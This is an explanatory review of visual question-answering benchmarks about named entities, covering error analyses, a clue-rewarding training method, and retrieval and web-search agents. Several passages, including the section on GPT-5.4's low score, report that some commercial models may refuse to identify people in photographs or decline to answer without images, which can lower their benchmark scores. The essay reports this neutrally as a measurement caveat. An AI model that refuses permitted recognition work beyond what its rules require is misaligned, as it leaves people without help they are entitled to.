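*ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities* (Lerner, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built from TriviaQA, a large collection of written trivia questions. A program found the person, place or thing that a question named, replaced the name with a phrase such as "this writer" or "she", and added a picture of the subject from Wikimedia Commons. One resulting question is "Which constituency did this man represent when he was Prime Minister?" The photograph shows Harold Macmillan, and the answer is Bromley.

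Some of the generated questions could be answered without the picture. One stated that "he" was the only British Prime Minister born outside the UK and asked for his country of birth, so anyone who has read about Bonar Law can answer it. Lerner and colleagues reviewed 5,700 generated questions by hand and reworded many of them. They discarded 2,000, mostly because the wording was too specific or they could find no suitable picture. Deciding what counted as too specific was difficult. When at least three of them judged the same 103 questions, their agreement on which to discard was only fair (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The final dataset has 3,700 questions about 2,400 entities, 43% of them people.

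Many of the remaining questions don't need the image, including the earlier example about the 30 pieces of silver. Chen and colleagues gave PaLM the test questions without the images, and it answered 31.5% correctly. The best retrieval system of the time scored 22.1% with the images. PaLM was far larger, so this comparison doesn't show that the images were useless. But on InfoSeek's human-written questions, PaLM scored only 5.6% without images.

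Frequent answers can't explain the difference, because the most common answer in ViQuAE accounts for only 0.3% of the questions. PaLM may have worked out the subject from the rest of the wording, or it may have seen the original trivia questions in its training text. Search experiments by Lerner and colleagues also suggest that the wording carries much of the information. Their best text search ranked a passage containing the answer first for 22.8% of questions, and adding the picture raised this only to 27.8%.

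Chen and colleagues estimate that 95.2% of ViQuAE's questions require knowledge, almost the same share as in InfoSeek. The dataset's weakness is that a model can sometimes find the right fact without recognising the picture.

### Sorting the errors of four reasoning models

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on ViQuAE's 1,257 test questions. For each wrong answer, GPT-6 Luna read the whole response, including the reasoning, and judged which entity the tested model had settled on. On average across the four models, 76.3% of the errors involved the wrong entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name of the entity it showed, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

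Naming the entity would therefore correct about 65% of all errors:

0.763 × 0.849 ≈ 0.65

This figure is approximate because it is the product of two averages. The other 35% of errors fall into two groups. In 23.7% of all errors, the model had identified the right entity. It may have lacked the fact, reasoned badly, or failed to retrieve a fact that it would have produced from the name, as in the previous section's experiments. In the remaining 11.5%, the model chose the wrong entity and still answered wrongly when given the right name. Most of these errors probably come from missing facts, and some from faulty questions or reference answers.

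ViQuAE's revealing wording probably does not inflate the 76.3%. When Min and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B simply to name what each picture showed, it was right 41.6% of the time, yet it answered 55.9% of the trivia questions about the same pictures. We can use this to find a lower limit for *g*, the model's accuracy on questions about entities that it can't name. Even if it correctly answered every question about the entities it could name,

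g ≥ (0.559 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) ≈ 0.24

So it answered at least 24% of the trivia questions about the other entities. It may have guessed some answers, and the wording of other questions may have helped it recognise the subject. Knowing that the man in the photograph was a Prime Minister, for instance, rules out almost everyone. Because the model got these questions right, they aren't counted as errors, and recognition looks like a smaller problem than it would with less revealing questions.

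The 84.9% is more likely to be too high than too low. Putting the name back largely restores the original trivia question, which has been public since 2017, so the models may have seen it and its answer in training. The models also give different answers on different attempts, so some of the errors would have disappeared if the researchers had asked the same questions again with the picture and no name.

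### Clues that bring an entity to mind

The written reasoning gives some idea of how recognition fails. One picture is an aerial view of a university campus with a large white domed stadium. In a failed attempt, the model lists the brick buildings, lawns and dome, infers a university in the American Midwest, and concludes that it is Northern Iowa. In a successful attempt, it recognises the stadium as the Carrier Dome and so identifies the campus as Syracuse University. In another picture, a painting of two bearded men, a model can identify Saints Peter and Paul if it notices the keys beside one of them, a traditional attribute of Saint Peter.

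Min and colleagues tested whether such details cause a model to recognise the entity. They used questions that ask only for the entity's name, and kept those that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it could evidently recognise these entities at least sometimes. They took one failed attempt at each question, found the first wrong name in its reasoning, and inserted either a distinctive clue or a further general description of the picture just before or just after that name. They then let the model continue from there eight times. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with inserting nothing.

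| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

Longer descriptions of the picture therefore help little, while the right detail helps even after the model has guessed wrong. The size of the difference is less informative, because the researchers kept a clue only if GPT-6 Luna could name the entity from it without the picture. Each clue is thus almost enough to identify the entity, and the model doesn't have to notice it in the picture because it is given in the text. Some clues also remove part of the recognition task, since a model that reads "Carrier Dome" no longer has to recognise the stadium. The experiment leaves out entities that a model never recognises, so it can't show whether clues would help with those.

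Based on these results, Min and colleagues developed a training method called ClueRL. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The model answers each naming question eight times, and GPT-6 Luna checks whether each answer is correct and whether the reasoning states a clue. Each response gets a score *a* for its answer and a score *c* for stating a clue, both measured relative to the other seven attempts. The training signal is *a* for most of the response, but for the tokens that state the clue it is

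a + λ · (L / S) · c

Here *L* is the average length of a response, *S* is the number of tokens that state the clue, and λ is a weight that the researchers chose for each model. Because *S* is much smaller than *L*, the clue tokens get a strong signal. When the researchers spread the clue reward over the whole response, accuracy on held-out naming questions was 43.1%, slightly below the 44.4% they got by rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy was 47.9% when they concentrated the reward on the clue.

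The training taught the models no facts about the entities in the tests, because every training question asked only for a name and the researchers removed all pictures of entities that appear in any test. Still, average accuracy on three sets of knowledge-based questions rose from 43.7% to 45.7% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 50.3% to 51.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. These gains of 2.0 and 1.6 points are small, but they are good evidence that the models had stored facts they weren't using. Rewarding correct names alone had already produced gains of 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the clue reward added less than a point for each model.

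Better recognition may not explain the whole gain. If the training had improved only recognition, accuracy should have risen less on knowledge-based questions than on naming questions, because a model sometimes guesses the fact without knowing the name and sometimes knows the name but not the fact. Qwen3.5-9B fits this pattern on ViQuAE, where it gained 2.4 points on the knowledge-based questions and 3.8 on naming. But Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.3 points on the knowledge-based questions and only 2.9 on naming. The smaller model also improved by more than four points on science questions from a general benchmark, where many answers depend on details of a diagram, so it may have learned to inspect pictures more carefully in general.

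### Recognition and recall outside trivia

Min and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck for reasoning models on knowledge-based questions. ViQuAE's questions make this result more likely, because trivia writers tend to choose facts that many people have heard of and that a model has probably read many times. Encyclopedic-VQA's questions are more obscure, and PaLM still missed most of the answers when it was given the name of the entity in the image. PaLM is an old model, but two benchmarks from early 2025 allow a similar check on stronger models.

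One is VisualSimpleQA, the set of paired questions from the first section. One of its picture questions shows a pair of ornate chairs and asks in which city their style originated. The text-only version asks where the Rococo style originated, and the answer to both is Paris. Wang and colleagues measure a model's visual weakness by its relative degradation, the share of its text-only accuracy that it loses when it has to use the picture:

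RD = (text-only score − picture score) / text-only score

GPT-4o's relative degradation is (77.6 − 67.6) / 77.6, or 12.9%. The measure also includes cases in which a model recognises the subject but fails to retrieve the fact. On the 129 hardest questions, GPT-4o's relative degradation was 34.3%. Wang and colleagues selected these questions for features that make both recognition and recall harder, such as a small or low-resolution subject and an obscure fact.

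*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,025 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, each paired with an "atomic" question about what the picture shows. For "In what year was the person in the image born?", the atomic question is who the person is. Cheng and colleagues took 569 difficult questions whose original and atomic versions differ, and tested models on the original question, the atomic question, and the original question with the atomic answer supplied as a hint.

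The table expresses both benchmarks' results in the same terms as the 65% from ViQuAE. The last column shows the proportion by which a model's error rate falls when the model is told what the picture shows.

| Benchmark | Model | From the picture | With the subject supplied | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualSimpleQA | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 77.6% | 31% |
| VisualSimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4% | 77.4% | 41% |
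| VisualSimpleQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.0% | 72.8% | 24% |
| VisualSimpleQA, hardest | GPT-4o | 37.2% | 56.6% | 31% |
| SimpleVQA, difficult | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 61.7% | 12% |
| SimpleVQA, difficult | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7% | 64.2% | 26% |
| SimpleVQA, difficult | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4% | 70.0% | 33% |

In every row, most of the errors remain after the model is told the subject of the image. The contrast with ViQuAE is slightly exaggerated because the table gives net figures. If supplying the subject corrected ten answers and spoiled two, the table would show a gain of eight, whereas the 65% counts corrections without subtracting spoiled answers. This is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

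Not all the remaining errors come from missing facts, especially in SimpleVQA, where some questions also involve arithmetic, reading text or counting. SimpleVQA also includes only questions that at least one of four models, including GPT-4o, had got wrong. VisualSimpleQA gives cleaner evidence, since its text-only questions contain everything that a model needs from the picture. GPT-4o got 22.4% of those wrong, and its error rate rose by only another ten percentage points when it had to use the picture, so recall was the larger problem on these questions.

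The two benchmarks also differ from ViQuAE in how much their wording reveals. Without images, the eight language models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored between 2.0% and 10.1% on SimpleVQA. These scores are lower partly because the models often declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 9% of the questions and got 22% of those right. Still, Qwen3.5-9B's results with images show a similar difference between the benchmarks. On SimpleVQA's English questions, it named 44.6% of the subjects and answered 43.8% of the original questions, whereas on ViQuAE it scored 14 points higher on the knowledge questions than on naming the subjects.

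#### The judge and the size of the models

The error analysis of Min and colleagues also depends on GPT-6 Luna's reading of each response. It sorted errors by the entity a model finally chose, so an error counts as a failure of recognition even if the model considered the right entity and then rejected it. For example, a model might reject Macmillan because it wrongly recalls that he was never Prime Minister, and the analysis would count this factual error as a failure to recognise him. Such cases are probably a minority, since 84.9% of the errors counted as recognition failures disappeared when the models were given the name.

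None of the four models has more than 30 billion parameters. A larger model would probably know more of the facts, and if nothing else changed, recognition failures would make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In the experiments with cultural concepts, larger Qwen models improved much more at describing things than at recognising them. But the leading models are also better at recognition than small ones, so the share could rise or fall.

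Recent scores for leading models on these two benchmarks are hard to find. The highest scores in the original papers, both from early 2025, were 67.6% for GPT-4o on VisualSimpleQA's picture questions and 52.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on all of SimpleVQA. In November 2026, Min and colleagues reported that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.2% on VisualSimpleQA, and 52.6% after they trained it. Researchers still use VisualSimpleQA, for example in *ReVision* (2026), which tests models that use tools.

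### WorldVQA: questions that ask only for a name

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which *ReVision* also uses, leaves out the second step. Its 3,500 questions ask a model only to name what a picture shows, from famous logos to rare species and crafts. It excludes pictures with text that gives the answer away and questions that require arithmetic or a further fact. A model has to be as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

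The table shows the scores from the paper, which appeared in February 2026 and predates the strongest current models.

| Model | WorldVQA |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |

These scores leave out questions about people because several commercial models refuse to identify anyone for privacy reasons, whether or not they can. *WorldVQA*, from the documentation for the testing tool EvalScope, lists 3,000 questions in eight categories, which matches the paper's 3,500 questions once those about people are removed.

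No model reached 50%, but the questions were selected to be difficult. Zhou and colleagues ran five leading models on the candidate questions, discarded those that all five answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the questions in the final set, none of the five models had answered correctly. Because the absolute scores depend heavily on this selection, they don't show what share of the things people might photograph a model can recognise. Differences between models are more informative.

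Even the ranking should be read with some care. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, built WorldVQA. It used Kimi and GPT models to suggest some of the entities, and Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each picture was clear enough to support its answer. A model might approve pictures more readily when it recognises the subject, which would favour Gemini. People also checked the questions, and GPT models did not obviously benefit from suggesting entities, so any such effect may be small.

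The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Gemini 3 Pro reported confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, but it was right less than half the time. An application that used these figures to decide when to look something up would often skip lookups it needed.

Zhou and colleagues found that the questions more models missed tended to be about rarer entities. They estimated how common each entity is from how often its name appears in a large collection of image captions. They conclude that the models lack knowledge of the rarer entities, and recommend training on more varied data. Min and colleagues call the same kind of failure a problem of recognition rather than knowledge, and recommend better reasoning.

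The two explanations probably apply to different entities. A model that names something in three of eight attempts has learned what it looks like, and a well-chosen clue can help the model name it more often. A model that fails every time may never have learned to connect that appearance with a name. On WorldVQA, small models seem to have more failures of this second kind. Min and colleagues could find a usable clue in the pictures for only 30.4% of the English questions, and their training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 20.5% to 22.3%. Recognition failures can therefore also reflect missing knowledge of what a thing looks like. Anyone choosing between more training pictures and better reasoning to improve a model would need to know which kind of failure is more common.

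## VC-VQA: facts recorded in pictures, and models that can search

In InfoSeek, Encyclopedic-VQA and ViQuAE, a model uses the picture to identify the entity the question is about, and the missing fact is recorded in text. Once the model has the entity's name, it hardly needs the picture. But some facts are recorded mainly in other pictures. An article about an actor rarely mentions what she wore to a particular premiere, though a photograph of her there shows it.

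*Beyond Entity Recognition*, by Ma and colleagues, introduced VC-VQA ("vision-centric" VQA), a benchmark that tests visual facts of this kind as well as textual ones. It has 30,000 questions, 10,000 for each of three types. The third example below paraphrases a question from the benchmark, and the first two are illustrations that fit the paper's definitions.

| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
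|---|---|---|
| Outside-picture | Find another picture of the same entity and get the answer from it | With a portrait of an actor: what colour was her coat at a certain premiere? |
| Appearance-to-fact | Use a visual description to pick out an entity, then recall or look up a fact about it | With a group photograph: where was the woman in the red dress born? |
| Fact-to-appearance | Use a fact to work out which entity the question means, then find it in the picture | With a group photograph: who was born in the United States, and where in the picture is that person? |

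To make an outside-picture question, Ma and colleagues started with a captioned Wikipedia picture of an entity in a specific scene. A VLM wrote a question and answer about what the picture showed. They then replaced the picture with another of the same entity, and a language model used the original caption to reword the question so that it described the original scene. For the other two types of question, they used pictures containing several entities and took the facts from Wikidata. Some of these pictures come from CelebTo, a collection of group photographs of celebrities.

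VC-VQA was not entirely new in testing visual knowledge from outside the supplied picture. *Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation with Dynamic VQA Dataset* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 59.6% of the 1,452 questions in an earlier dataset, Dyn-VQA, as needing such knowledge. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present Dyn-VQA, like most earlier datasets, as relying on text alone for outside knowledge. VC-VQA's clearer contributions are its size and a fixed collection of sources in which its creators marked the evidence for each answer.

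### Four settings for the same questions

Ma and colleagues tested 21 models closed-book, with the correct evidence, and with a fixed knowledge base to search. The evidence is the sentence or picture that contains the answer, plus the names of the relevant entities. The knowledge base contains Wikipedia text and pictures about the dataset's entities and others easily confused with them.

One model, Qwen3.6-27B, also searched the open web, so its scores allow a comparison of all four settings.

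| Comparison | What the difference estimates | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book and evidence | The benefit of a perfect search | 46.5%, 86.7% |
| Closed-book and knowledge base | The benefit of an actual search in a fixed collection | 46.5%, 53.5% |
| Closed-book and web | The benefit of an actual web search | 46.5%, 54.8% |
| Knowledge base and evidence | The cost of imperfect searching in the fixed collection | 53.5%, 86.7% |
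| Web and evidence | The cost of imperfect searching on the web | 54.8%, 86.7% |
| Knowledge base and web | The effect of changing both the source and the search tools | 53.5%, 54.8% |

Searching the web or the knowledge base raised the model's score by only about a fifth of the 40 points that perfect evidence added. The last comparison, between the two kinds of search, is the least informative because the web system had five tools and the knowledge-base system had three, and the 1.3-point difference is barely larger than the variation between web runs.

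### Names help with textual facts, not visual ones

Ma and colleagues also ran an oracle-name test. This table averages the scores of all 21 models.

| Type of question | Closed-book | With names | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-picture | 52.1% | 53.0% | 81.7% |
| Appearance-to-fact | 38.3% | 74.2% | 88.9% |
| Fact-to-appearance | 38.2% | 79.6% | 89.1% |

Providing names raised scores by about 39 points on the two question types that rely on textual facts, but by only about one point on outside-picture questions. Given an actor's name, a model can often recall where she was born, but the name is not enough to determine what she wore on a particular evening.

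The 39-point gain slightly overstates the effect, because the answer to a fact-to-appearance question has to include the person's name, so supplying the name gives away half of the answer. The 36-point gain on appearance-to-fact questions is a better estimate. As with ViQuAE, the main difficulty in these questions is recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 60.2% to 88.4% when it had the names, and the evidence raised it only to 89.9%, so the model could already recall nearly all of these facts.

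Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the best overall closed-book score, 57.1%. When given the evidence, it scored 89.9%. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 90% with the evidence, at 90.1%, though Ma and colleagues contrast the 57.1% with accuracy above 90% when models have the evidence.

#### Why the answer has to include a name

An earlier form of the fact-to-appearance questions asked only for a visual detail, such as the colour of the clothes worn by the person born in the United States. Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.5% on these and Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4%. When the questions also required the name, the scores fell to 40.3% and 44.8%.

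Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to guessing, since a photograph of three people offers at most three colours to choose from. But a random choice would be right only about a third of the time, so the models must have had other help, perhaps from pictures with fewer people, clues in the wording, or recognising someone without being able to produce the name. If models often recognised people they couldn't name, requiring a name makes them look worse at connecting facts with pictures than they are.

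#### Half the visual facts without the right picture

In the closed-book test, the models got a surprisingly high 52% of outside-picture questions right without the picture that contains the answer. They also had similar scores despite their different sizes, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 52.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.0%. The same two models were 20 points apart on appearance-to-fact questions.

Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models store more text but not many more visual facts. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how a small model answers half of the questions correctly. A likely reason is that the supplied picture often shows the same detail as the missing one. A tower is usually the same colour in two photographs, and a footballer may wear the same shirt. Such questions need no outside picture, so the rise from 52% to 82% with evidence is a better guide to how much the outside pictures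 contribute than the questions' label.

Guessing from the wording of the questions can explain only a small part of the 52%. Without any picture, the models averaged 5% on the whole benchmark. Even if all those correct answers had been to outside-picture questions, the models would have got only 15% of that type right. However, a model may decline to answer when it has no picture, so this test could underestimate how often models can guess correctly.

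In another test, Ma and colleagues replaced each picture with a detailed written description, and the average fell from 43% to 11%. They take this as evidence that text cannot preserve what the pictures show. But Qwen3.5-9B wrote the descriptions, and it probably failed to name many of the people pictured. Scores might have been much higher if the descriptions had included the names, at least on the two types that rely on textual facts.

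Models also scored lower when they had to connect two pictures. They averaged 82% on outside-picture questions when given the evidence picture alongside the original, compared with 91% when asked directly about the evidence picture.

### Did some models refuse to name people?

GPT-5.4 scored 23.8% on appearance-to-fact questions, below both Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.2%) and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B (39.9%). On outside-picture questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same, at 56.6% and 57.0%.

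Gemini scores 60.2% from the picture and 88.4% when given the entity's name, so it keeps 68% of its oracle-name score. GPT-5.4 keeps 31% (23.8 / 77.0). If it had also kept 68%, it would have scored about 52%. So about eight points of the 36-point difference between the models come from how well they answer once they have the name. The other 28 or so come from identifying the entity, which GPT-5.4 may have been unable or unwilling to do.

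A model may have been unwilling to answer some questions, because the pictures include celebrities, whom some commercial models decline to identify. Ma and colleagues do not mention refusals, but they marked every answer right or wrong, so a refusal would presumably have counted as an error. The only direct evidence comes from *M³-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark of questions that combine facts about several entities. It warns that GPT-4o may score lower because it tends to refuse questions about people. *M³-VQA* has the same lead author and also uses CelebTo, but it does not test GPT-5.4. On VC-VQA's appearance-to-fact questions, GPT-4o scored 10.4%, the lowest of all 21 models.

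GPT-5.4 may also be worse at recognition. On WorldVQA, whose published scores leave out questions about people, GPT-5.2 did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro. That result comes from earlier models and different questions, but it suggests that refusals may not explain the whole difference.

The retrieval results also don't show whether GPT-5.4 refused to name people or failed to recognise what was pictured. When it received text and pictures from the knowledge base, its score on appearance-to-fact questions rose from 23.8% to 46.7%. A model that refuses to name faces but uses names it reads in captions would improve in this way. But InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, improved similarly, from 17.8% to 36.0%, and it may have recognised few of the entities without retrieval. Counting the refusals, or scoring pictures of people separately from the rest, would show which explanation is right. Until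 someone does this, GPT-5.4's overall score of 37.5% is poor evidence of what it can recognise or recall.

### Searching a fixed collection

Ma and colleagues compared two ways of searching their knowledge base. The simpler one turns the picture and the question into vectors, averages them, and fetches the closest matches in a single step. The other uses an agent, a model that plans its own steps. The agent can crop the picture and search for pictures and text, and it continues until it judges that it has enough evidence.

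Averaged over the 21 models, accuracy was 42.8% closed-book, 46.9% with the simple search and 50.8% with the agent. The models that had scored lowest gained the most. With the agent, GPT-4o rose from 27.3% to 49.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 57.1% to 61.9%. The simple search lowered Gemini's accuracy on appearance-to-fact questions by about one percentage point.

Both methods usually missed the evidence. Depending on the question type, the simple search found it for 26.5% to 38.4% of questions, and the agent for 34.6% to 46.5%. These figures are low for a fairly small collection. It covers the dataset's 5,549 entities and up to six similar ones for each, or at most about 39,000, whereas systems for Encyclopedic-VQA have to search two million articles. Group photographs probably make the search harder, because a single vector for the whole picture mixes several people together. The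 agent can crop the picture to one person, which may explain part of its lead.

Qwen3.6-27B planned the agent's searches for all 21 models, and each model only had to answer from what the agent found. The agent's scores therefore do not measure how well each model can search.

### What the open web adds

On the web, Qwen3.6-27B planned the searches and wrote the answers. It could crop pictures, search for text, browse pages, use words to search for pictures, and run a reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to a given one. The researchers also removed the two kinds of image search one at a time.

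| Setting | Outside-picture | Appearance-to-fact | Fact-to-appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53.2% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| Web, all tools | 62.2% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Web, no image search by words | 30.8% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| Web, no reverse image search | 56.4% | 43.8% | 45.7% |

Without reverse image search, most of the benefit of web access disappeared for all three types. This fits the idea that the agent uses the search to identify entities, which it has to do before it can look anything up.

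Without the tool for finding images by text query, the agent's score on outside-picture questions fell by half, to 30.8%. Ma and colleagues take this to confirm that the questions depend on outside pictures. But the reduced score is also 22 points below the closed-book score, and an agent that only lacked the right picture should have done about as well as a model with no search. Searching with the wrong tools seems to have made it worse, perhaps because it relied on irrelevant pages or gave up when it found no evidence instead of using the picture it was given. The full agent's nine-point gain over the closed-book score is therefore a fairer measure of what the web contributed than the 31-point drop.

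### Search skill and a changing web

If a model's score can change this much depending on how it uses its tools, a web-based score measures search skill as well as knowledge. *VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this with several models on the same 169 questions. One question starts from an *Iron Man* poster. The model has to identify the actor at the top right, find his acclaimed 2023 film, and say who played the character dressed in black in a scene by a lake. The table gives scores with no search, with text search and page browsing, and with image tools added.

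| Model | No search | Text search | Text and image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best without search but fell behind three other models when all of them had every tool. Kimi gained almost nothing from text search but nearly 20 points from the image tools. Zhang and colleagues link this to how often it searched for pictures. These searches made up 18.9% of its tool calls, compared with 9.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.4 points when it received the image tools, which they attribute to misuse of the tools. That loss amounts to only nine questions, so some of it could be chance.

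The sources also change between tests. Ma and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and scores in the web setting varied by up to one point in either direction, twice as much as in the other settings. The changes could be larger over months, as pages disappear, search engines reorder their results, and people post benchmark questions with the answers. The same model could therefore score differently next year.

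MM-BrowseComp has 224 questions. According to *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a later test of the same kind, it puts visual evidence both in the question and in the pages that a model has to browse. Zhang and colleagues object that the key evidence is often in videos or special files that a model's tools cannot open. A model may therefore fail such a question even if it searched well.

Most answers in Dyn-VQA change over time. One question, for example, shows the actor Cillian Murphy and asks for his latest film. Li and colleagues classify 26.5% of the questions as having answers that change quickly and 34.0% as having answers that change slowly. In 2024, GPT-4V without retrieval scored 17.6% on the quickly changing questions and 40.8% on those whose answers never change. The score is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. A search agent built on the same model scored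 44.0% and 54.5%, so searching helped more on the quickly changing questions. People have to keep updating the reference answers, though, or a system that finds Murphy's newest film will score lower than one that recalls an older film.

### WikiVQABench: people check that a question needs outside knowledge

Ma and colleagues asked experts to answer 900 VC-VQA questions from the evidence, and the experts agreed with the dataset 98.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the dataset's answers are right, but it does not show that each question needs outside knowledge. In *WikiVQABench*, Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) had reviewers check whether every question did.

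A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia captions and Wikidata facts, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. One picture, for example, shows a ruined temple in Lebanon. The question is which city the temple is in, and the options are Byblos, Tripoli, Beirut and Sidon. Reviewers rejected questions that contained errors, did not fit the picture, or could be answered from the picture alone. They kept 344 of the 2,369 questions and reworded some of those.

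The 15 models that Shbita and colleagues tested scored between 24.7% and 75.6%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the weakest model, SmolVLM-256M, showed no sign of knowing anything the questions asked. The best, InternVL3-78B, also benefited from guessing. If it knew a share *s* of the answers and chose at random on the rest, then

s + (1 − s) / 4 = 0.756

which gives an *s* of about 67%. The true share is lower if the model could rule out some of the wrong options.

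It is hard to tell how often that was possible, because the reviewers saw the correct answer highlighted and so could not easily judge whether someone could have reached it by elimination. A question-only test would have helped to check this, but Shbita and colleagues do not report one.

The reviewers also checked only whether a question needed knowledge from outside the picture, not whether an adult would have to look it up. They passed a question about which country a sport comes from, which many people know, and questions about the codes a medical index assigns to its subjects, which almost nobody knows by heart. Shbita and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the scores don't show which kind the models got right.
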